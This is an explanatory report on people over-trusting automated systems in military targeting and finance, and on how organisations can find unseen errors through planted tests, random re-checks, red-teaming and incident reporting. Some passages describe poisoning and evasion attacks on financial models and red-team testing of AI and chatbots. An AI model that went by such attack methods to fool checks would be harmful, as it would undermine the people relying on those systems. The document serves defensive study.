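An officer might not know how often a system is wrong, because it can display high confidence without being accurate. In 2021, a US Air Force general described an experimental targeting tool that was right about 25% of the time but displayed 90% confidence. According to Military Times, he said the problem was that it had been trained on the wrong data. Officers could over-trust a tool like this from its first day in use, before it had any track record.

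The cases differ in how much a good record could have contributed.

| Case | Possible role of a good record | Other reasons for deferring |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Perceived success in 1991 | A one-minute deadline; training to trust the system |
| Lavender | A sample that was about 90% right | Pressure for targets; instructions to treat names almost as orders |
| Minab | None reported | Compressed planning; an official database entry |
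| Chinese ship | Unknown for the chatbot; plausible for ordinary intelligence reports | The standard format; pressure for speed |
| Somalia | None reported for Maven | Too little is known about individual decisions |

If a good record causes people to check less, officers are likely to check a system less the longer it works well, even if their workload stays the same, whereas if time pressure is the cause, they are likely to check more as soon as they have fewer targets to review. The laboratory evidence on time pressure is mixed. Shaw and Nave found that hurried people followed wrong advice no more often than others, but the hurried participants still had 30 seconds for a short puzzle, while a targeting officer may need to request a new satellite image and wait for it.

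Quotas and authority can have the same effect as over-trust, even when an officer distrusts the system. A junior officer may suspect that a name is wrong but approve it because rejecting it would mean missing a quota or defying a commander. Asking officers in private how likely each target is to be wrong would help to distinguish this from over-trust, because an officer who was merely obeying might give a higher figure than one who trusted the system too much.

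Researchers could test the effect of format by putting the same false claim into a chatbot transcript and a standard intelligence report. If officers caught it more often in the transcript, the report's appearance would be part of the problem. Researchers could then label a version of the report as written by AI to see whether disclosure helps.

Public failures are also a biased sample for judging how common each cause is. Journalists learned about most of these cases because someone had died or a conflict had nearly started, and because insiders were willing to talk. Witnesses can describe haste and bad orders, but an officer who has slowly stopped checking a reliable system may not have noticed the change, and so may have nothing to tell an investigator.

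## Do failures in finance fit the explanation?

Financial firms record their trades and losses, and regulators can make them hand over internal emails and documents, so investigators can usually reconstruct a financial failure in more detail than a military one. But the largest well-documented losses came from simple statistical models and ordinary software. Evidence about attacks on modern machine-learning models in finance comes mostly from laboratories.

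### Mortgage ratings before 2008

A lender can pool thousands of home loans and sell investors claims on the repayments. These claims, called mortgage-backed securities, come in layers. When borrowers default, investors in the bottom layer lose money first, and those in the top layer lose money only after every layer below is wiped out. Before 2008, banks also bought lower layers from many pools, combined them, and divided the result into new layers, creating a type of collateralised debt obligation (CDO). Rating agencies, which grade debts by how likely they are to default, gave most of such a CDO their top grade, AAA, even when the layers it was built from had only a middling grade, BBB.

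That was reasonable only if the BBB layers were unlikely to default together. The agencies estimated this with statistical models much simpler than modern machine learning. Analysts chose the equations and set the most important number themselves. This was the correlation between defaults, which is 0 if they are unrelated and close to 1 if they nearly always happen together. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) draws on 87 interviews to trace how analysts chose it. Standard & Poor's (S&P) assumed 0.3 for two securities of the same kind, such as those based on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit records). Moody's used a similar figure.

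The ratings depended heavily on this correlation. Suppose a CDO contains a very large number of securities, each with a 5% chance of default. In the simplest model of the type the agencies used, the chance that at least half of them default is about 1 in 750 if the correlation is 0.3, but 1 in 30 if it is 0.8.

Analysts had some reason to think 0.3 was cautious, since one estimate based on mortgage losses from 1995 to 2002 was only 0.06. But those were calm years for housing, and the agencies had little data on the riskier new types of mortgage, or on how any mortgages performed when house prices stagnated or fell. Market participants also pointed out that US house prices had not fallen substantially nationwide since the Great Depression. By the rule of three, 70 years without such a fall would still be consistent with a 4% chance of one each year, or about 19% over five years.

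House prices then fell across the country from 2006, and borrowers in different states defaulted at the same time. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), S&P had estimated a 0.12% chance that a AAA-rated CDO would default within five years, but about 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate.

The later a bank had issued a CDO, the worse it did. MacKenzie's figures cover CDOs based on mortgage-backed and similar securities.

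| Issued in | Share with an "event of default" |
|---|---|
| 2005 | About 30% |
| First half of 2006 | Over 40% |
| Second half of 2006 | Over 70% |
| 2007 | Over 80% |

An event of default usually meant that the pool's value had fallen below the face value of its AAA layers, so these percentages are not the share of AAA investors who went unpaid. According to a statement quoted in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*, Moody's gave its top rating to $869 billion of mortgage securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

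### Fees, rules and divided teams

The complacency explanation partly fits this case. The assumptions looked safe because there had been few defaults, and analysts at Moody's and S&P told Senate investigators that they relied heavily on their models' outputs. But *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the report of that investigation, found that analysts at both agencies knew about the growing risks in the mortgage market. The agencies also had a financial reason to give high ratings, because accurate ones might have put investors off and slowed the business from which the agencies earned their fees.

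People also overrode the models. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The AAA layers were on average 12.1% larger than one agency's model implied, and CDOs with larger adjustments later performed worse. If the agency had followed its model and its own default standards, the AAA layers would have been rated BBB on average. Analysts who enlarged a layer beyond the model's limit were not over-trusting the model, although the model could still have been too optimistic.

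Fees do not explain everything either, and the way the agencies divided the work probably mattered too. MacKenzie found that one team rated the mortgage securities and gave them credit for spreading risk across many borrowers and regions. Another team took those ratings as given and rated the CDO, giving it credit for spreading risk again, even though a national fall in house prices would hit everything in it. The agencies also earned fees on a similar product built from corporate debt, but they did not make this mistake with it. A single team rated that product by examining all the underlying debts together.

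Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency looked through to the underlying mortgages out of curiosity and got a correlation of about 0.8. They never wrote up the result, because their method was crude and rating these CDOs was not their responsibility at the time. An organisation can therefore miss an error that some of its staff have almost found, even if long success has not made anyone careless.

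Many investors had little choice about relying on the ratings. In one survey MacKenzie cites, 74% of US fund managers worked under rules that barred them from buying anything below a minimum rating. The CDO boom also displaced some of the most careful investors. Buyers of the lower layers of mortgage securities used to scrutinise the loans because they would lose money first, but CDO builders replaced them and passed the risk on.

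### Knight Capital's unread warnings

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost over $460 million because of a software fault on 1 August 2012. The software followed rules that programmers had written, and no machine-learning model was involved. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

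The fault was in a router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the code that counted the shares this function had traded, without testing whether the function still worked.

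When customers' orders reached the eighth server, the old function began trading and could not detect when to stop. It turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones and traded 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight's systems had begun sending warnings at 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened. Staff received 97 automatic emails that named the router and the old function, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

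This looks like complacency, but the SEC order does not record how many similar emails staff usually received or how often one mattered. If nearly all of them were trivial, ignoring them was closer to disuse, the reaction to false alarms that Parasuraman and Riley described. Or perhaps no one was responsible for reading them. A bank could repeat the mistake with a machine-learning model by sending messages about unusual inputs to a shared mailbox that no one has to check.

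Senior staff did see a huge position building when the market opened. The account holding it had a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen did not show the limit, and nothing stopped the trading automatically when the account exceeded it. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on the old function there as well.

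Knight's earlier reviews fit the explanation better. In 2011, its compliance staff listed the firm's controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that Knight met the rules. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, a different system used leftover test data to quote prices in the live market, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders. This visible, costly failure did not make the firm much more careful in general, so a lack of bad experiences cannot be the whole explanation.

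The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. Suppose such a check cost $500 and caught 90% of mistakes. By the rule for when a check is worthwhile, Knight should have made it if the chance of a $460 million loss was above about 1 in 800,000 per installation.

### Zillow's house-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, had published automated estimates of house prices for over a decade before it started Zillow Offers in 2018. The business bought houses directly from owners, made light repairs and tried to resell them within months. Algorithms helped set the prices, and in 2021 Zillow began using its published estimate as an initial cash offer for some houses. It bought 3,805 houses in the second quarter of that year and 9,680 in the third.

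In November 2021, Zillow announced it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the recorded value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It also forecast further losses of $240 million to $265 million. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company had expected.

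Trust with poor specificity could have contributed to the losses. Estimating what a house is worth today is easier than forecasting its price several months later, so a good record at estimating is weak evidence of skill at forecasting. The houses Zillow bought were also not a random sample of those it valued. Suppose a model values half of all houses 5% too high and half 5% too low, so its average error is zero. If owners know what their houses are worth and accept only the high offers, the company overpays by 5% on every purchase. On 9,680 houses worth $400,000 each, that would cost about $194 million. Real owners know less about what their houses are worth and may accept a low price for a quick sale, so the effect is usually smaller.

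Managers may instead have caused the losses by trying to grow too fast. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that Zillow had tried to catch up with competitors by offering well above the market value that its own algorithm and analysts had estimated. If so, Zillow overrode its model, as the rating agency had done, and trust in the model's record cannot explain the extra money it offered.

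Zillow's larger competitor Opendoor, which also relied on algorithms, stayed in business. This suggests Zillow's management made a difference. But Opendoor lost $928 million in the third quarter of 2022, after the housing market weakened, so avoiding Zillow's mistakes did not make the business safe. Outsiders would need the model's forecast, the final offer and the resale price for each house to work out how much of Zillow's losses came from the model and how much from its managers.

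### People who adapt to the model

House owners respond to an offer once, whereas criminals can keep adjusting to a bank's fraud or money-laundering model. They learn something about what the bank can detect from each payment that goes through and each account it closes. The bank then retrains its model on cases it has caught, which may leave out the criminals' most effective methods.

People can adapt to a model without meaning to attack it. In the years before 2008, lenders could sell their mortgages to be repackaged and rated, so they lost less if a borrower defaulted. MacKenzie cites three papers, each using a different method, that found this led lenders to screen applicants less carefully. As a result, the default rates of earlier borrowers were a poor guide to how often new borrowers would default.

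In their survey, Zeng and colleagues classify 17 kinds of attack on financial AI. Besides poisoning and evasion, these include attacks on the systems around a model, such as identity checks. A model's outputs may become inputs to later decisions, so a small manipulation can have lasting effects. Zeng and colleagues note that researchers have tested many defences only on simplified benchmarks, so those defences may not work in a bank.

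One laboratory study suggests that attacks do more damage in bad economic times. Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, divided loans from 2014 and 2015 on the American platform Lending Club into calm and stressed periods. She did this using the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing, and trained one model on each group. She then simulated an evasion attack by making small changes to the inputs, and measured how well each model still ranked borrowers.

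Her main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Both models scored a perfect 1.0000 before the attack. The table shows what the attack changed.

| Effect of the attack | Calm | Stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | 0.0446 | 0.0877 |
| Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | 40.5 | 38.2 |
| Rise in expected loss per loan | $334 | $320 |

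Baviskar's headline result is that AUROC fell 1.97 times as much in stressed periods as in calm ones. But accuracy fell slightly more in calm periods, and expected losses, the measure closest to a lender's interests, also rose slightly more in calm periods. The result therefore depends on the choice of measure.

There are stronger reasons for doubt. Real lenders cannot predict defaults perfectly, so a score of 1.0000 suggests that the data may have contained information recorded after the loans had gone bad. Baviskar also reports that the attack made the stressed model miss more defaulters, but the miss rates do not match the paper's description of them. If 17.4% of borrowers default and a model flags only the riskiest 10%, it must miss at least 42% of the defaulters, yet the paper gives 2.9%. The calm model was also trained on about 64% more loans, which might have made it more robust. Finally,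 the stock market was volatile for some weeks in 2014 and 2015, but there was no financial crisis.

Nobody lost any money in this experiment, and evidence of real losses from attacks on models is scarce. Kovačević, Radenković and Nikolić (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and cybersecurity in banking sector*, write that attackers poisoned the training data of a financial institution's fraud model so that it approved fraudulent transactions. They do not name the institution, give a date or cite a direct source, so readers cannot check whether the attack happened. Payment fraud in Europe causes losses of billions of euros a year, but the totals do not separate payments that fooled a model from those made by customers whom criminals had deceived.

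### When many firms rely on one model

If one bank's model misjudges a type of loan, the other banks can usually absorb the damage, but banks that use the same model all make the mistake at once. Suppose each of twenty banks uses a model with a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the models are unrelated, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is practically zero. If the banks share one model, there is a 1% chance that it fails at all twenty at once, although each bank's own risk is unchanged.

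No bank can see this difference in its own error rate. Comparing error rates with other banks doesn't help much, because twenty good records of the same model in the same calm economy are little better than one for predicting how it will perform in a recession. Comparing them could even increase over-trust if each bank treats the others' satisfaction as independent confirmation. A fraudster who finds a weakness at one bank can also try it at the other nineteen.

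Credit ratings before 2008 worked much this way. S&P and Moody's each rated between 85% and 95% of all CDOs, so most investors relied on the same two firms, which used nearly the same correlation. When the ratings failed, large institutions lost money at the same time. According to MacKenzie, CDOs based on mortgage-backed and similar securities cost Citigroup $34.1 billion, the insurer AIG $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion.

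Financial authorities now have similar concerns about AI. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. A 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority found that a third of the AI uses firms reported came from outside suppliers, and that 46% of firms only partly understood the AI they used. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring such risks and lacked comparable data. Neither the Committee nor the Board reported a crisis caused by shared AI models.

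Sharing a model also has benefits. A supplier that serves twenty banks sees more attacks than any one of them, and can correct a weakness for all of them at once. Without the shared model, a small bank might use a worse one of its own. Banks could keep some of these benefits and still limit simultaneous errors by checking samples of the shared model's decisions by hand or against a different model.

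### Daily fraud and rare crises

Fraud teams have an advantage over targeting officers because customers report many of the frauds that a model misses. Fraud teams also deal with fraudsters every day. Parasuraman and Manzey found that noticing a failure can reverse learned carelessness, so this steady supply of failures should help keep fraud analysts alert. A targeting officer may approve targets for months without learning whether any were wrong, and may meet few enemy decoys before a war begins.

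The advantage is smaller for money laundering, which often has no victim to complain, and it nearly disappears for rare crises. A bank may have millions of loans on record but only one or two recessions, and the number of recessions matters much more than the number of loans for learning how borrowers behave in a recession. Even data from a recent recession can mislead. In 2020, many governments supported incomes and let borrowers postpone payments, which kept defaults low while economies shrank. A credit model trained on that year might predict too few defaults in a severe recession without such measures.

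The same bank could therefore have a vigilant fraud team and a complacent credit department. Researchers could test this by following both through several years of economic growth. If a lack of visible failures causes complacency, credit staff should gradually challenge their models less while fraud staff keep checking about as much. If both reduce their checks equally when budgets shrink, cost pressure would be the better explanation.

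## How can an organisation find the errors it does not see?

When nobody complains about a model's mistakes, an organisation has to look for them. It can plant known errors in normal work, re-check a random sample of decisions, attack its own systems, and make it safe for staff to report what went wrong.

### Planting errors in normal work

A seeded test is a known error or simulated threat that testers place in normal work to check whether staff catch it. The best-studied example is threat image projection in airport security. While a screener examines X-ray images of passengers' bags, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1% and 4% of them. When the screener presses a button to report a suspected threat, the software immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the software removes it and the screener checks the bag again for real weapons. The fakes give screeners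 feedback and make threats less rare, which may help because people miss more targets when targets are rare.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. If screeners missed more than a tenth of the fakes, about 100 tests each were enough for a rough comparison, in which 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. Experts recommend at least 80% when a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 80% took 159 to 324 tests per screener, depending on the half-year.

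The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who had done better on the projected threats were more likely to find the real items, so the projected threats measured a relevant skill. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the projected ones. An airport should therefore not assume that a screener who catches 90% of projected threats would catch 90% of real ones.

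Planted cases can also show how much announced tests overstate people's accuracy. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. The rarity of cancer in normal screening probably explains much of the gap, although the radiologists also knew in the laboratory that they were in a study.

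*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes a similar gap in medical laboratories. Most had perfect scores on announced tests, but the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower when the samples arrived disguised as ordinary work. Some had given the announced samples to their most experienced staff or analysed them repeatedly. US military drug-testing laboratories have used disguised samples since the 1980s but have not published the results in scientific journals.

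The same article describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the police, tests its own analysts. Its quality staff invent a case, give it a real police case number and the name of an officer who has agreed to help, and send the evidence through the usual property room. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed about 900 planted samples. They made no errors on 381 blood-alcohol samples, which puts an upper bound of about 0.8% on their error rate. They also made no errors on 25 firearms cases, but that sample is so small that the upper bound is 11%.

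### What a score of 70 out of 100 means

Suppose a bank plants 100 errors in its fraud analysts' work and they catch 70. The estimated catch rate is 70%, and the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.09

The true catch rate is therefore probably between 61% and 79%. To halve the margin, the bank would need four times as many tests.

A bank can plant known errors and use the share its analysts catch to estimate how many real errors they miss. If the analysts catch 70% of errors and found 14 real ones last month, there were about 20 in total, and six are still undiscovered. If the catch rate could be anywhere from 61% to 79%, the total would be between 18 and 23, before allowing for chance variation in the number of real errors found. The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If analysts catch only half of the real ones, the total is 28.

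An average can also hide a serious weakness. The analysts might have caught all 50 of the obvious errors but only 20 of the 50 subtle ones. The bank should therefore report the two rates separately, even though the margin of error on 20 out of 50 is wider, at about 14 points.

### Fraud alerts and sanctions lists

To test its analysts, a bank could copy a confirmed fraud from last year, change the names and dates, attach a low fraud score and put the payment in their queue. An analyst who releases it may have relied too much on the score. To test the model too, the bank would send the payment through the whole system and see whether an alert appears.

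The bank has to keep these test cases from affecting anyone. The account should belong to the bank, and the phone number on it should ring at the testers' desk, so that no real customer gets a call or a blocked card. A filter should hold back any report about them to the police or a regulator. The testers need to remove the cases from the loss figures and the data engineers use to retrain the model. Houston's laboratory had a similar problem with fingerprints. The local sheriff's office lets it put five fake records at a time into the regional database and removes them afterwards, but the laboratory had not found an acceptable way to test with the national DNA database.

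Testing analysts with planted alerts can take little staff time. If an analyst handles 200 alerts a day at two minutes each, and 1% are planted, 100 tests take 50 working days and use a little over three hours of the analyst's time. Writing convincing cases would probably take longer.

British regulators already use planted names to test sanctions screening, in which software compares customers and payments with a list of people and companies under sanctions. Genuine matches are so rare that firms learn little from their own records about whether the software works. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that 95% of firms that screened had found no true match among their clients since 2022. A firm with no matches could have no sanctioned clients, or software that fails to recognise them.

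The FCA's test can separate these explanations. UK Finance's *New data driven approach utilising supervisory technology* explains that firms run invented data through their screening systems. According to A-Team Insight, the systems identified the right party in 90% of alerts for exact names, but in only 75% for names with a small change, such as a different spelling. Some systems excluded one-word names or cut off long ones, and some firms had to ask their suppliers why a name had produced no alert. Many of these faults are in ordinary software, so a bank would not find them by testing only its machine-learning model.

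Artificial data contains only the patterns that its makers thought of. The FCA has built an artificial data set with money-laundering patterns hidden in it, but it warns firms not to let this replace real-world testing, according to TLT's *FCA synthetic data and anti money laundering project report*.

### Target recommendations

Planting errors to test officers is much more dangerous in targeting. To find out whether officers would notice that the model has marked a water truck as a rocket launcher, testers have to let them approve a strike on it and make sure that the approval never reaches a weapon.

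In the radiologists' study, Evans and colleagues kept the hospital from acting on planted cases by telling radiologists that a case was planted only when they tried to file a final abnormal report. An army could likewise have its software reveal the test and delete the planted target as soon as an officer approves it, and have someone outside the team check that the target was deleted. Suppose the software fails to delete one planted target in 1,000, and the checker misses one undeleted target in 100. If these failures are independent, one planted target in 100,000 would get past both checks. But a single fault, such as a corrupted list of test cases, could defeat both.

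That risk is too high when a mistake could kill people. It is safer to run the test on a separate copy of the system that has no connection to strike planning, using images recorded on earlier days. Officers would know that their approvals could not lead to a strike, so they might be more careful than usual, as the medical laboratories were, or less careful because nobody could get hurt. The army could reduce the extra care by making these sessions routine and planting only a few errors in each. The result would still be a less realistic measure than a bank could get.

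### When staff recognise the test

Seeded tests lose much of their value if people can tell which cases are fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 X-ray images from their own airport to which software had added a threat. The screeners judged that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% for those in bags. Screeners could therefore score well partly by looking for bad editing.

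Repetition causes a similar problem. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over the four years, but they could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or just more familiar with the pictures. Screeners may also wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the software indicates that it contains no fake. An analyst could make a comparable mistake by dismissing a real fraud as a test.

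Houston's laboratory gives analysts a $10 gift card if they correctly report a planted case and explain what gave it away. Those who mistake a real case for a planted one owe the director a dollar. Blood-test analysts noticed that the handwriting on the forms was too neat, so the quality staff began filling them in with their other hand. A fingerprint specialist spotted a fake because "no one holds a crowbar like this". Analysts recognised fewer than 5% of the first 317 planted blood samples.

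A bank could use the same reward and leave the recognised cases out of its score. It should also replace any test that nearly everyone passes, and occasionally compare the results with those from a harder, more realistic exercise, as the airport did with real prohibited items. Even then, the catch rate for planted errors is better for comparing one year with the next than for predicting exactly how many real errors staff will catch.

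### Re-checking decisions at random

Planted errors test whether staff catch the kinds of mistakes that somebody has already imagined. To find other kinds, an organisation has to re-check real decisions that nobody suspects are wrong.

The sample that reviewers re-check should include both approved and rejected cases, because they contain different mistakes. A bank has to check approved payments to find missed frauds and blocked payments to find legitimate ones it stopped. An army that re-checked only the vehicles its model had marked would never find a launcher the model had overlooked. Mixing approved and rejected cases also keeps reviewers from knowing the original decision on each case, as they would if, for example, every payment in a batch had gone through.

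The reviewer should not see the model's score or the first analyst's decision, since either could lead them to repeat the original mistake. Knowing how a case turned out can also distort a review. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of how many cancers radiologists miss have ranged from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewers knew that cancer had appeared later. A bank should therefore have reviewers record their judgement before telling them about any complaint.

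Blind reviewers can still miss the same error if they all start from the same outdated record, like the database entry for the school in Minab. An army could instead give the reviewer only the coordinates and ask what is there now. A bank could phone the customer. These checks take more work, but they use evidence that the first decision did not.

The rarer a failure is, the more checks it takes to find. If a failure affects a share p of cases, the rule of three says that about 3/p checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. In the earlier example of a bank with a million payments, the model let 995,200 payments through, of which 200, or about one in 5,000, were fraudulent. The bank would need to check about 15,000 of the payments let through to have a 95% chance of finding a single missed fraud. At ten minutes each, that is 2,500 hours of work. If reviewers recognise only 70% of the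 frauds they check, the bank needs about 21,000 checks.

A bank can save time by looking where fraud is more likely. Suppose 150 of the 200 missed frauds are among 50,000 payments that scored just below the alert threshold. Checking 1,000 of those gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the bank also checks 1,000 of the 945,200 lower-scoring payments and finds nothing, that group could still contain about 2,800 frauds. The bank should check that group too, because it would include any fraudster who has learned to get very low scores. It should choose payments at random within each group and report each group's results separately.

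### Attacking the system on purpose

Random checks can miss an attack that has not happened yet or that happens only once. A red team can build such an attack and find out whether it works, how much access and effort it takes, and whether anyone notices, which a test of accuracy on past cases cannot establish.

The team should attack the whole system rather than the model alone. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that many published attacks assume access that a real attacker would not have. One example is an attack on software that looks for suspicious access to hospital records. Even the weaker version of the attack assumed that a member of staff knew about nearly 25,000 access requests from one week, while a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would know of 140. Many attacks also need a long series of trial inputs, which an alert security team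 could notice. Testing the model by itself would overstate the danger from such attacks and could miss an easier route, such as a weak password.

Banks already have a framework for testing their defences with realistic attacks. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required the European Union's most important financial firms to undergo "threat-led penetration testing", normally at least every three years. Testers use the methods of real criminals against live systems, and only a few people at the firm know about the test. The Bank of England has run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014. These programmes cover a firm's computer systems in general, so a bank could pass without anyone trying to get a fraudulent payment past its fraud-detection model.

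Military programmes for testing AI are newer. SABER, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, aims to create a red team that can test AI on battlefield systems. In a pilot that the Pentagon's AI office reported in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested chatbots for possible use in military medicine and found over 800 potential problems. The findings are good evidence that the problems existed, but they don't show how often the problems would occur in normal use.

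A red team can also measure the chance that staff would notice an attack. In an earlier example, a bank's engineers put the chance that someone had attacked their model last year at 20%. If staff notice 14 of 20 staged attacks, the estimated chance of noticing one is 70%, so a year without a detected attack should lower the engineers' estimate from 20% to 7%. Because 20 is a small sample, the revised estimate could reasonably fall between about 3% and 12%. Real attackers may also be harder to notice than the red team.

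Red teams find only the weaknesses they test for, but comparing the findings of two teams that work separately can give a rough estimate of how many remain. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, with six in common. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, so it may have found about half of all the weaknesses, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about four. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to miss the weaknesses that are hard to find. The teams should therefore also record the attacks that failed and those they had no time to try, so that nobody takes a short list of findings as proof that the system is safe.

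### Making it safe to report

Staff often know about errors that no test has found. Aviation has the best-known system for getting people to disclose them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how NASA collects confidential reports of safety incidents for the US aviation regulator, the FAA. NASA cannot punish pilots, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, although accidents and crimes do not qualify.

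European aviation combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details and protects people who report honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) takes this as proof that reporting can be made a duty without punishing the people who report. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that aviation also depends on keeping airlines, regulators and accident investigators separate, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

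Incident-reporting schemes for AI are much less developed. The main public databases lack the activity logs and system details that an investigator needs, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that also covers hazards that could have caused harm, but it relies on news stories, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026). Near misses inside a bank or an army rarely make the news. MITRE runs a scheme that lets organisations share details of attacks on AI anonymously, which may bring in cases that a public database would miss.

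The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The Act counts credit scoring as high-risk but exempts fraud detection, and it does not apply to purely military systems, so the duty will not cover many of the models used in defence and finance. It may also not cover a near miss if nobody was harmed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* treats explicit coverage of near misses as one criterion for judging a country's reporting arrangements.

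Besides wanting to avoid embarrassment, firms may worry that a detailed incident report could reveal how a valuable model works. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that this fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. Firms also lack a standard definition of an AI incident and a common reporting format, and they have little incentive to disclose incidents, according to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025). Reporting can be slow even when it is mandatory. In 2025, British financial firms took an average of 116 days to report a suspected sanctions breach after identifying it, according to the FCA.

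Secrecy makes it harder to report errors in armed forces, and an officer who reports a mistaken strike could also be providing evidence against themselves or a commander. An army could run a classified reporting scheme whose staff have security clearance but are outside the chain of command that approves targets. It could promise not to discipline people for reporting near misses and honest mistakes, but it could not reasonably promise immunity for war crimes.

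A useful report would record the model's version, input and score, what the operator saw and did, and what prevented the harm. The last item matters most for near misses, because it shows whether a safeguard worked or everyone was lucky. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) stresses that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk. Someone has to investigate them, and Knight Capital's 97 unread emails show what can happen when nobody has that job.

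A unit with 40 error reports may be safer than one with two if its staff are more willing to report, and a manager who rewards low numbers will teach staff to keep quiet. Airlines partly address this problem with line operations safety audits, in which trained observers sit in on normal flights and record errors whether or not the crew would have reported them. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) proposes a global database of AI incidents in finance, drawing on both these audits and confidential reporting.

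Seeded tests can also help estimate how many errors go unnoticed or unreported. Suppose analysts catch 70 of 100 planted errors but report only 14 of those 70, a fifth. If they also reported 30 real errors that year, they probably caught about 150, out of about 214 that occurred. The estimate would be too low if people are more reluctant to report real mistakes than planted ones, which is likely when the mistake is their own.

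## Which training, job design and rules keep people checking?

If a bank plants errors in a model's output and finds that its analysts miss 30 of every 100, it can warn them that the model is fallible. Warnings are easy to give, but letting people see a system fail may work better.

### Practising with a system that fails

*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which 24 participants managed a simulated life-support system with software that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, all were told that the software could be wrong, but only one group saw it give wrong diagnoses. The researchers had worked out which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis, so they could measure checking against a standard, as Moray and Inagaki had demanded.

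People who had seen failures in training later checked more of the necessary readings, but still not all of them. Too few participants followed a wrong diagnosis to show whether the training prevents such commission errors. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey's review for the conclusion that training alone does not prevent errors caused by automation bias.

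A bank could train analysts on old cases in which the model's score was badly wrong. These should include frauds that the model missed, because an analyst who has practised only on false alarms may learn to question alerts but still trust the model when it raises none. The effect of the training may fade, since an analyst could see thousands of correct outputs in the months that follow.

Another option is to occasionally give people the whole task back. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people supervise software that monitored a simulated aircraft's engines. All groups caught few of the software's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some participants then did the monitoring by hand for ten minutes, and caught more failures after the software took over again. A bank could regularly give its analysts a batch of payments without scores, which would also keep their skills in use. The experiment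 measured the benefit for less than an hour, so the bank would have to find out how often to repeat the exercise.

### Deciding before seeing the output

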